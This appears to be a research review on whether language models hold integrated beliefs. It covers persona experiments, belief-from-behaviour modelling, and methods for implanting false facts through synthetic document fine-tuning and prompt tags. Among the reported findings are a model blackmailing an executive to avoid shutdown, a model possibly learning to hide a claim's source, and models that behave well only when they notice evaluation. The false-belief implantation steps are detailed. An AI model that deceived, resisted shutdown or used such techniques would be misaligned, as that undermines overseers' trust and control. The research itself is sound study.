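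This could be because the network has acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests, or because the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, as the operating system view suggests. In either case, post-training changed a prediction about an event that the Assistant doesn't control. The network is therefore not a neutral record of the world that the Assistant consults, at least for coin flips in stories about the Assistant.

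In the comments on the post, one critic objected that Marks and colleagues could have explained the opposite results equally well for most of their evidence. If training on insecure code had not caused emergent misalignment, they could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning but poorly trained programmers. Marks replied that the code in question looks malicious, and that an opposite result would be harder to explain for the outdated bird names. The critic conceded that the bird names were a better case. The objection is still a good reason to prefer experiments for which the competing views make clear predictions in advance.

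Another reader doubted that the distinction between the Assistant and the network would survive much heavier reinforcement learning, which would make the network less like a text predictor. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how well their account will hold up as post-training increases.

### Teaching a model that it is mistaken

If the Assistant is a character that the network predicts, the network should reproduce the character's mistakes even when the network contains the correct information. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested this directly by training Qwen3-32B, a chat model from Alibaba, on the claim that "Qwen3" holds a particular false belief, and then checking whether the model asserted that belief.

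They distinguished two hypotheses. Under the predictor hypothesis, the network predicts what the Qwen3 persona would say, based on what it has learned about that persona. Under the just-persona hypothesis, there is no predictor separate from the persona, and the model pursues Qwen3's values using everything the network knows.

They illustrate the difference with an untested example. Suppose a model learns that Qwen3 believes chlorine gas, which is harmful, is safe for humans. A predictor would call the gas safe when playing Qwen3 and harmful when playing another assistant. A model that is just the persona would call the gas harmful in both cases, because Qwen3 values honesty and doesn't want to hurt anyone.

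The team taught each belief through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents that treat a claim as true. Here the claim was "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The team mixed about 20,000 generated documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, with twice as many ordinary web pages. None of the generated documents showed Qwen3 making the mistake in a conversation.

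The researchers then asked eight questions about Qwen3's supposed error and eight about the subject itself, four times each. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it expressed the false belief. They repeated this without a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) and with four different ones. The first told the model that it was Qwen3, and the second, longer prompt added product information and rules of conduct. The third asked it to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could, and the fourth told it that it was Claude.

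### Harmless and harmful mistakes

One set of documents stated that Qwen3 wrongly believes that pyruvate dehydrogenase, an enzyme complex, works without lipoic acid. After training, the model reported under every system prompt that Qwen3 makes this error. It was more likely to make the error itself when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3, and most likely when asked to role-play Qwen3.

In one hand-picked pair of answers, the model answered as Qwen3 that the enzyme can function without lipoic acid, and invented a chemical mechanism to explain how. When it answered as Claude, it said this was false and correctly described what lipoic acid does. Both answers came from the same weights, so the correct fact was available to the network even though the Qwen3 persona denied it.

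Similar false beliefs about carnitine and about the metal in another enzyme gave the same general result, but two other harmless cases didn't. The model seldom adopted a false belief about hemoglobin. The false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space appeared as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen3 prompts. That misconception is common in ordinary text, so the Claude prompt was a poor control.

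The model adopted harmful errors less often than harmless ones. For example, the documents claimed that Qwen3 thinks nickel carbonyl, a very toxic compound, forms only in industrial conditions, when it can form at room temperature. The model adopted this error less often than the harmless ones under the two prompts that identified it as Qwen3. Adoption was also low for errors about diethyl ether and hydrofluoric acid. The model rarely claimed that eating laundry detergent pods is safe unless asked to role-play.

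If the documents were equally convincing, a pure predictor would have no reason to treat harmful false claims differently from harmless ones. The researchers think the simulator may be more like an actor with values of its own. The harmful claims may also have been less plausible, but the researchers doubt that this explains much, because earlier work implanted far less plausible claims. A commenter suggested that safety training had taught the model to avoid dangerous statements, which would make it adopt fewer harmful claims whether or not the network predicts a persona.

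Reasoning before answering also slowed the change. The false beliefs appeared within 500 training steps under the two Qwen3 prompts when the model answered directly, but it took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score when it reasoned first. This may be because reasoning gives the model a chance to recall the correct fact, which the documents repeated.

### Does Qwen3 know what happened after its cutoff?

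The researchers also tested whether the model would withhold facts that Qwen3 could not have learned. They taught it that Qwen3's training data ends in October 2024, explained what a knowledge cutoff is, and trained it on true facts about later events, such as Mark Carney's victory in the 2025 Canadian election. If the model predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should refuse to give these facts when answering as Qwen3, even though it has learned them.

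| System prompt | Refusals after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| "You are Claude" | 2% |
| "You are Qwen3" | 5% |
| Long Qwen3 prompt | 6% |
| Role-play Qwen3 | 17% |

The order fits the predictor hypothesis, but the effect is small. Before the model learned the facts, it refused 36–56% of the time, depending on the prompt. After learning them, it usually gave the answer even when answering as Qwen3. The researchers remark that if the network is predicting a persona, the persona seems to know everything the network knows.

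Some of the remaining difference may not come from the training. The long prompt gives a cutoff of January 2025 and includes an instruction for Qwen3 to acknowledge this limitation when asked about later news. Following this instruction would make the model less likely to answer questions about the Canadian election. The count also includes every refusal, whether or not the model mentioned its cutoff.

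### Prediction or following instructions?

The researchers had thought a much stronger effect was plausible, and they regard the result as mostly negative for the predictor hypothesis. They think Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3.

Even the partial effect may have another cause, because "You are Qwen3" could act as an instruction to behave the way the documents say Qwen3 behaves. Companies train assistants to take on personas assigned by a system prompt, and the researchers consider it very plausible that this explains their results. They propose training the identity into the model and then testing it without a system prompt. The errors should become less common if they came from following instructions, but persist or increase if they came from predicting a persona.

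The model made the lipoic acid error less often with no system prompt than with one that named Qwen3. Alibaba trained the model to be Qwen3, so it presumably has that identity by default, and a predictor should make Qwen3's mistakes even without a prompt that names it. The result therefore fits the instruction explanation better, although the prompt may also have made the identity more prominent.

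The researchers also put the documents in the conversation instead of training on them. The model then accepted that Qwen3 has the false belief, but did not adopt the belief itself under any system prompt. This is a much weaker intervention than training, because the context held at most 30,000 tokens, or about 30 documents, compared with 20,000 documents in training. The setup was also odd, because a user supplied many documents about the model and then asked about their subject. The researchers suggest that safety training may teach models not to adopt strange behavior from context.

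The null result may have little to do with personas. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed invented facts in a marked section of the system prompt of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. When it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Models thus seem to treat such text as a source to cite, even when the text makes no claim about who they are.

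In another of the Qwen3 tests, documents in the model's context did change its behavior. The documents said that Qwen3 refuses innocent questions about China, such as what to bring to a funeral in Beijing. With them in context, the model refused such questions more often, but no more often when answering as Qwen3 than as Claude, which suggests that it wasn't predicting Qwen3's behavior specifically. After training on the documents, the model refused more often as Qwen3 than as Claude.

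Both hypotheses allow the network to store the correct fact about lipoic acid once, along with a separate fact about what Qwen3 believes. They differ on which of the two determines the Assistant's answer. The negative result for the predictor hypothesis and the partial effect are therefore both compatible with a single, integrated world model. The researchers didn't examine the model's activations, so we don't know whether it represented the claim as false while asserting it as Qwen3. A truth probe could test this, as in the Darwin case.

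### Do worldviews change with the persona?

A network could also have general assumptions that stay the same under every persona. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, propose that models have such worldviews, deeper than personas. They gave eight models from six laboratories two surveys based on research on people. One measures "primal" beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous. The other has 42 questions about human nature, morality, knowledge and reality.

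The team compared each model's usual answers with its answers as an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. Answering as an AI agent or a philosopher left the primal beliefs unchanged, and answering as either accountant shifted them only slightly. All four identities had more effect on the second survey. For example, the philosopher's answers moved toward a spiritual view of reality, and the accountant's moved toward hierarchical authority.

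Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that primal beliefs are more like stable dispositions. But you can't tell much about whether someone finds the world safe from the fact that they are a philosopher, so a model could rebuild its whole worldview for each persona and give much the same answers. A better test would use characters with opposed views of the world, such as a contented optimist and someone who sees threats everywhere. The team came closer to this with a prompt that set out contemplative principles, including boundless care. The prompt raised the models' ratings of the world as safe and alive, and shifted more than half of the positions in the second survey.

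Conversation between two copies of a model also had a broad effect. After 60 messages, scores rose on all four scales of primal beliefs, and more positions changed on the second survey than under an identity prompt. The dialogue's opening instructions explain only part of this, because they had less effect on their own.

Post-training may also affect how a model rates the world. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, but the chat version gave significantly lower ratings. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harm could darken its view of the world. Another explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that the base model answers as a typical human author and the chat model answers as the Assistant, so the network's picture of the world could be the same in both. The surveys can't distinguish these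 explanations because they record only answers, and the team recommends looking for internal representations that correspond to those answers.

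## Predicting many decisions from one inferred belief

Surveys like those of Lopez-Sola and colleagues record a model's answers about the world, but a belief should also affect decisions. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will give a high probability when asked, and will also order a test. Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for this connection in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked a model many different questions about the same case and tried to predict the responses from a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The predictions worked well for the most capable models, and this is the best behavioral evidence so far that a model's responses have a common source.

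### Two accounts of belief

Whether such a result shows that a model has beliefs depends on what a belief is. Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, as defined by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett, who holds that any system we can predict well in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The definition doesn't mention the system's internals. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) accept that a belief need not have any particular internal counterpart.

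Being predictable is not enough to show that a system has beliefs. We can predict a clock perfectly without assuming that it believes anything. Wilder adds in *do llms have beliefs* that we could explain any behavior by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. For example, we could say that a model turns down a good bet because it wants to lose. Interpretationists therefore need a standard of rationality that limits which explanations they allow.

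Other philosophers hold that belief requires a suitable internal state. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that this state must involve believing the information it carries about the world, because a representation of rain tomorrow could also be a hope or a supposition.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions for such a representation, each of which it can meet to some degree. It should be accurate on questions whose answers the model ought to know, and coherent when claims are reworded or combined. It should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works for every subject. The model should also use it to produce its output. Uniformity is the condition closest to the integrated picture. A truth direction that reverses between subjects fails this condition, as the one in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did between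 "larger than" and "smaller than". Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might instead track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

They also doubt that behavior alone can reveal a model's beliefs. We can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the event they choose happens. A model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about one, so they prefer to look inside the model, where researchers can inspect and change everything. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues the opposite, that methods of looking inside are too fragile and need grounding in behavior. The probes that reversed during Lampinen and colleagues' conversations lend this some support.

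### Doubts about measured confidence

Measuring how strongly a model believes something raises further problems. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines three common methods: asking the model how confident it is, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes".

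The first method randomly draws one of several figures the model might have reported. The third measures confidence in a word instead of a claim, because the model could also have agreed by writing "sure" or "probably".

The second method depends on temperature, a setting chosen by the user that controls how random the output is. A temperature of T raises the odds between two possible words to the power 1/T. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model asked who directed *Fight Club* gives one name 75% of the time and another 25%, which is odds of 3 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, so the model gives the first name 90% of the time. At 2 they fall to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so the frequencies can't all measure its confidence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but they still see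 no clear reason why the frequencies should then match what the model believes.

Smolin and Wilder treat each response as a noisy measurement of an underlying belief and ask whether the measurements agree.

### Sixteen questions about one unknown

Their cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, the model reads the profile of a real patient, and the unknown is whether that patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, the model reads about two conditions in a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average response was higher under the first condition.

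Each case has 16 questions, each in a separate prompt that repeats the case and asks the model to reason before answering. Three questions ask for a probability, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision. One is a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 present four cutoffs in three ways each. The table shows the versions of one cutoff for kidney disease.

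| Framing | What the prompt specifies |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Costs | Missing a patient with the disease costs twice as much as screening one without it |

These are equivalent for anyone who maximizes the expected result. If the disease has probability p, a bet that gains r points when the disease is present and loses 1 point otherwise is worth p·r − (1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1), which is one third when r is 2. The other bets gain 4, 9 or 19 points, so their cutoffs are 20%, 10% and 5%.

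Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the responses have nothing else in common. For a decision with a stated cutoff τ, one version of their formula is:

logit P(act) = α + β·[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The offset α measures a general tendency to act or not act, and the slope β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. If the belief z is 0.6 and the cutoff τ is 1/3, their odds are 1.5 and 0.5. With a slope of 1 and no offset, the odds of acting are 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the chance of acting is 0.75. With a slope of 4, the odds become 3⁴ = 81 and the chance rises to 0.99. A model with a steep slope almost always acts when its belief is clearly above the cutoff, and the more capable models came closer to this.

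The main analysis is more permissive because it gives each decision its own offset and slope. The slope must be positive, so a stronger belief cannot make the model less likely to act. Without restrictions like this, one number could encode any pattern of behavior, so a good fit would mean little.

### How well one number predicts

The researchers fitted the formulas for nine models and then tested them on new cases. They inferred z from the three probability questions to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, which extends AUROC to responses with more than two values, and by R², the share of variation in responses that the predictions explain. The most capable models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and the results broadly followed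 a general ranking of capability.

The predictions also held for framings and domains not used in the fitting. For example, the formula could predict bets in one domain after being fitted to thresholds and costs in the other two. For the best models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models got much worse.

Smolin and Wilder then allowed two hidden numbers per case instead of one. If a model used one estimate when reporting probabilities and a different one when betting, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made no detectable difference in any of the three domains, and neither did replacing the straight-line relationship between the two logits with a more flexible curve.

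They also tested whether the decisions used information that z leaves out. Suppose two groups of patients have the same z, but the model screens only one group, and that group turns out to have more disease. The model must have used something about the patients that z missed. Among patients with the same z, the most capable models' decisions were only weakly related to outcomes.

A single number, z, can fit responses that contradict each other. A model might give an event a 60% probability and still refuse a bet that pays 2 to 1, because its cutoff for bets is too high. If it refuses such bets consistently, z still predicts the refusals. Weaker models often set a higher cutoff for bets than for the equivalent thresholds or costs. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose cutoffs were closest to those in their instructions.

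The results answer part of Keeling and Street's concern about reported confidence. In the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the advantage over chance that all the other available responses gave together. The hypothetical bets were also informative, even though nobody paid the model. But Keeling and Street interpret scientists as attributing mental states that cause behavior, and consistent choices don't establish that such states exist. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

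### Agreement without a common store

On an interpretationist account, the best models behave as though they have one belief per case. This is a form of unity, but it does not establish the integrated picture, which is a claim about how a model stores facts.

If two doctors are competent, one's estimates of each patient's chance of kidney disease will predict the other's decisions about whom to screen, even if they have never met. This is because the estimates and decisions depend on the same evidence. Two separate mechanisms in a model could agree for the same reason. This would also help explain why the fit improves with capability, since more accurate mechanisms can differ less from each other.

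The test with two hidden numbers counts somewhat against this explanation. If reports and decisions came from mechanisms with different errors, a second number should have captured the difference. A more direct check would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's reports. If that worked almost as well as using the first model's own reports, most of the agreement would come from the evidence. Smolin and Wilder don't report this comparison.

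The cases also differ from the facts in the transfer experiments because the weights don't store whether a player called Jamie is a werewolf. The model estimates this from the transcript each time it reads one, and the experiment shows that it forms similar estimates for different purposes. It could form similar estimates even if it had learned facts about kidneys separately in English and Persian.

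The prompts vary the decision and how it is framed, but not the persona, language or preceding conversation, where the evidence for context-bound world models is stronger. The answers of Gemma 3 27B, one of the nine models, about chakras changed completely in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment. The two findings are compatible because a model's beliefs can be consistent within each context but differ between contexts.

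One training experiment does vary the role. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models on immediate reactions that stem from one core belief. The models' choices shifted toward that belief, although the training data contained only the reactions. In roles that weren't used in training, the shift was 44–88% as large as in the trained roles. There would have been no shift in these other roles if the belief were confined to the trained ones, and about the same shift if every role shared it equally, so the result falls in between. However, some roles may give a model less opportunity to express the belief, so the smaller shift doesn't necessarily come from how the model stores it.

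Smolin and Wilder's method could test personas more directly. Researchers could ask the Assistant for probabilities and another character for decisions, then see whether one inferred probability still predicts both. If it did, that would be good evidence that the two share a belief. If it didn't, the model might still have a single record of the facts alongside a record of what the character thinks, so the researchers would also have to examine the model's activations.

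### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model (the weights) or to an instance (the weights together with a particular text). They chose 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without asking for a number. They then sampled five separate probability estimates from the end of each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 estimates for each model in each domain.

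If the weights alone determined the belief, estimates that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than estimates that followed different reasoning. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

A branch is one piece of reasoning and the estimates that follow it. The ICC was typically about 0.5, so around half of the variation in a model's estimates for one case came from which reasoning it happened to write. Each model had the same weights and evidence every time but reached different conclusions.

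The ICC doesn't show how far apart those conclusions were. If estimates vary by about 10 percentage points between branches and 10 within them, the ICC is 10²/(10² + 10²) = 0.5. It is also 0.5 if both figures are 1 point, even though shifts that small would hardly matter.

In a second test, the researchers generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case, each forming a separate branch, and asked all 16 questions in every branch. They then predicted responses in one branch using evidence from either that branch or a different one. Evidence from the same branch generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better. Evidence from a different branch usually did better than chance, so instances with the same weights tend to hold similar but not identical beliefs.

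### Network, instance or persona

An interpretationist can decide what holds a belief by asking which candidate gives the best predictions without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman favor instances of the model over the model as a whole on these grounds.

Beckmann and Butlin, who also reject the model as a whole, add an argument for instances based on what happens inside the model. The hardware is a poor candidate, because one chip can serve many conversations and one conversation can move between data centers. But a large flow of information from earlier tokens to later ones, including features that represent facts and plans, continues throughout a conversation. If the conversation moves to another machine, that machine can rebuild almost the same activations by processing the transcript again with the same weights. A different model given the transcript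 would build its own activations, possibly with different content. Because the same model can rebuild its activations from a transcript, Smolin and Wilder could replay a piece of reasoning before each of their 16 questions and treat the results as coming from the same instance.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin showed that these activations help determine which persona is speaking. They took a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited the stored activations for the model's own earlier turns without changing the text. Asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and the edited one called itself a language model in all ten. The model was therefore not simply reconstructing the persona from the words each time. The questions were about the model's nature, experiences and values, so the experiment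 doesn't show whether its factual beliefs also changed.

When a conversation moves from one character to another, each character's beliefs are more consistent than the conversation as a whole, which may be a reason to attribute beliefs to personas rather than instances. Post-training also makes the Assistant recur across conversations, as the persona selection model describes. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that a new persona still has access to everything processed earlier in the conversation. If a user tells the Assistant where she was born, the next character can use that information.

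Whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single instance may depend on the belief. A model's knowledge that kidney disease becomes more common with age comes from its weights, so every instance can draw on it. Its estimate for a particular patient depends partly on the reasoning it has just written, so that estimate belongs more naturally to the instance. Wilder leaves open whether an agent beneath the personas also has its own beliefs.

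## Implanting a false fact and seeing how far it spreads

A model's estimate for one patient may last only as long as the conversation that produced it. Facts in the weights last longer, but further training can change them, so researchers can change a fact in one context and test whether the change shows up in others. If the model has one store of facts, the change should show up in all of them. Researchers usually implant a falsehood, because a model that starts giving the false answer has probably learned it from the edit.

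### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is the method that taught Qwen3-32B about its supposed errors. In its usual form, the documents come from an imaginary world in which the claim is true. Take the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when they normally use 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted such claims in four steps:

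1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that this world would contain, such as textbooks and news articles. It then came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them.
3. The team put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
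4. They trained a chat model to predict this text, as in pretraining, but with the LoRA method.

Implanting each claim took 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. The documents had to be varied, because a model trained on paraphrases of the original description still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it less often elsewhere. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

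Developers mostly want SDF for testing. Sutradhar and Roger give the example of a model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being evaluated. If developers could make it believe otherwise, they could see how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. Developers also use SDF to build models with known faults, on which they can practice detecting problems, and to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. For these purposes the model has to act on the implanted claim, because a model that only repeats it may behave as it did before.

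### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument. The third part is whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembles its representations of facts learned in pretraining.

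They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per claim, and they kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit calculates a change to selected weights so that the internal state for a subject leads to a new answer, and is designed to leave the model's other knowledge unchanged.

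To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or describing safety rules for a commercial bakery. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which should be higher if ovens run hotter. Models given false facts through prompting or SDF passed these tests on most claims, while those edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed. One SDF model had learned the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, it included this effect in its plan and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it.

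Beliefs implanted by SDF withstood challenges better than those implanted by prompting. The team told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave in, but SDF models kept most of their implanted beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning didn't help the models reject the false claims either. In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, the model changed sides partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

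In the internal tests, a standard truth probe trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false after SDF. But it did the same after prompting, even though prompted models soon dropped the claim under pressure. The probe may have detected which answer fitted the prompt, as the probes may have done in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. A good score on a standard probe is therefore weak evidence that an edit has changed what a model believes.

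Slocum and colleagues also designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. If the probe identified an implanted falsehood as false, some direction in the activations still distinguished it from true claims.

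| Type of claim | Example | SDF claims that escaped the strict probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | None |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

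The model may still have believed some of the claims the probe caught. When the team broke the probe down into recognizable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have picked up traces of their style. The implanted true claims came from similar documents, which should limit this problem but may not remove it.

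### Why basic facts resist

Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the most fragile. After SDF, Llama used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it correctly called the law false when asked to critique a text that asserted it. We would expect this result from an edit if LLMs hold many context-bound world models.

The probability that the original model gave to a false claim in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in how well SDF implanted it. One likely reason is that a basic fact is connected to many others. The true law of gravity affects orbits, the length of the year and much other physics, and it appears in a vast amount of training text. Training on 20 million tokens can strengthen a new answer without weakening every association that leads to the old one. Asking the model to find errors encourages it to look for conflicts, so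 it is likely to use one of those associations. Few other facts depend on how Roman concrete repairs itself, so the model has less knowledge that conflicts with a false account.

On this explanation, the model could store both laws in the same place, like the two cures that models accepted in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, and the task would determine which one it retrieves. More varied training does seem to make the new answer more likely. When Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents supporting one egregious claim from 40,000 to 2,000, without reducing the total amount of training, belief in the claim fell from 80% to 50%.

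### Disclaimers, pretending and tags

Warning a model that a claim is false often fails to stop it from learning the claim. Slocum and colleagues opened each document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This disclaimer weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked about the documents, Llama could easily tell from the disclaimer that they were false, yet it still learned from them.

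Telling the model to pretend did keep the false belief from persisting once the system prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats in which that prompt set out the false claims, stated that they were false and told the model to act as if they were true. They suggest that the model learned to play a role without changing its own beliefs. This would fit the results of Sturgeon and colleagues, whose models learned to speak like Darwin when fine-tuned on his answers, without much change in their truth readings. A simpler explanation may be that the false claims were already in the prompt, so the model could predict the replies without storing the claims in its weights.

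The tag in step 3 of SDF has a different effect because it contains no information about the claim. Without the tag and the web pages, models tended to bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model with false beliefs about the drug Relyvrio might mention it when asked about careers in healthcare policy. When every document starts with the tag, the model can learn that the subject tends to come up after the tag. The tag doesn't appear in ordinary chats, because users don't type it and the researchers didn't train the model to produce it. The model therefore mentions the subject less in those chats, though it still believes the claim about as strongly.

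### A belief that a prompt can switch on

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim in its prompt. They put a claim between special tags in the system prompt, followed it with a document that treated the claim as true, and trained the model to predict only the document. They did this with many claims, so the model could predict the documents better by relying on whatever the tags contained. Some examples had true claims in the tags, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tags as a sign of falsehood. Others had empty tags or no tags, to teach the model to answer normally.

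They then gave the model false claims it had never seen. The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tags or the prompt in either the reasoning or the answer. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The number of claims mattered more than the number of documents per claim, which made little difference beyond about 100. In one example, the prompt claimed that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model recalled the date as if it were its own knowledge, took the current year to be 2023 and answered 28.

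The claims in this test came from the same generator as the training claims. The belief rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets, but it also rose with the number of training claims, from about 0.16 at 100 to about 0.6 at 4,000.

### Reading suppressed doubts with the Jacobian lens

A model could learn to go along with the tags while still registering the claim as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates activations from the middle of the network into words that they make the model more likely to produce, including words that never appear in its answer. It does so by approximating the effect of a middle layer on the last one:

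final activations ≈ J · h

Here h is the list of activations at the middle layer, and J is a grid of numbers that researchers estimate from sample texts. The model's output layer then converts the result into a ranking of words. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model read the claim.

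| Model and claim | Average count |
|---|---|
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| Original model, true claim | 0.007 |
| SDF model, the false claim it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF model, a false claim that another model learned | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, false claim in the tags | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, true claim in the tags | 0.010 |

The prompt-conditioned model gave almost no sign of treating the false claim as false. Training had changed the other models' weights, which might have stopped the lens from working on them. The researchers therefore fitted a new lens to each trained model and got similar results.

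They also compared false statements inside the tags with the same kind of statements placed directly in the system prompt. The trained models' count was at most 0.01 inside the tags and 0.31 to 0.34 outside them, well below the original model's 1.74. Training had therefore made the models somewhat less likely to register falsehoods anywhere in the system prompt, and the tags reduced the count almost to zero.

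A low count means only that certain words are missing from the top ten. The model could represent its doubts in a form that the lens doesn't translate into those words. The count also didn't predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend. After two rebuttals from a user, that model still held the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but it was no more likely to keep holding claims with lower counts.

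### What the switch leaves in place

Models trained by ordinary SDF resisted challenges better. The prompt-conditioned model also did worse on claims about events after its training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt because it had no knowledge of them. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of answers followed the false claim, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt, so the model had mostly learned to follow the tags.

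Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the claim's source, even in its reasoning. This brought the belief rate level with SDF on some tests. But the researchers note that the reward was almost the same as the definition of the belief rate, so the model may simply have learned to hide where the claim came from.

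The method has also not yet produced the kind of test that motivated it. The researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 trials with no added claim, and in 8 of 120 when the tags contained a statement that the situation was real. The researchers don't claim that the model believed the statement.

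A belief that depends on a tag is context-bound at the level of activations, because the same model treats a claim as true when the tags contain it and as false, or at least more doubtful, when they don't. The weights could still hold a single world model. The model never saw the test claims in training, so it can't have a separate store that contains them. It needs only its ordinary store of facts and a learned tendency to treat tagged claims as true even when they conflict with those facts. The original facts must remain in the weights, since the model goes back to using them without the tags. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained the model to do this, so their experiment shows that training can make a model's beliefs depend on its prompt, but not that ordinary post-training does.

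### Edits that stay in one language

Slocum and colleagues used only English documents to train Llama on the false claims, but it gave the false answer just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This is good evidence that Llama stores the claims in a form shared across languages, although claims about cakes and gravity involve familiar concepts, which models are most likely to share.

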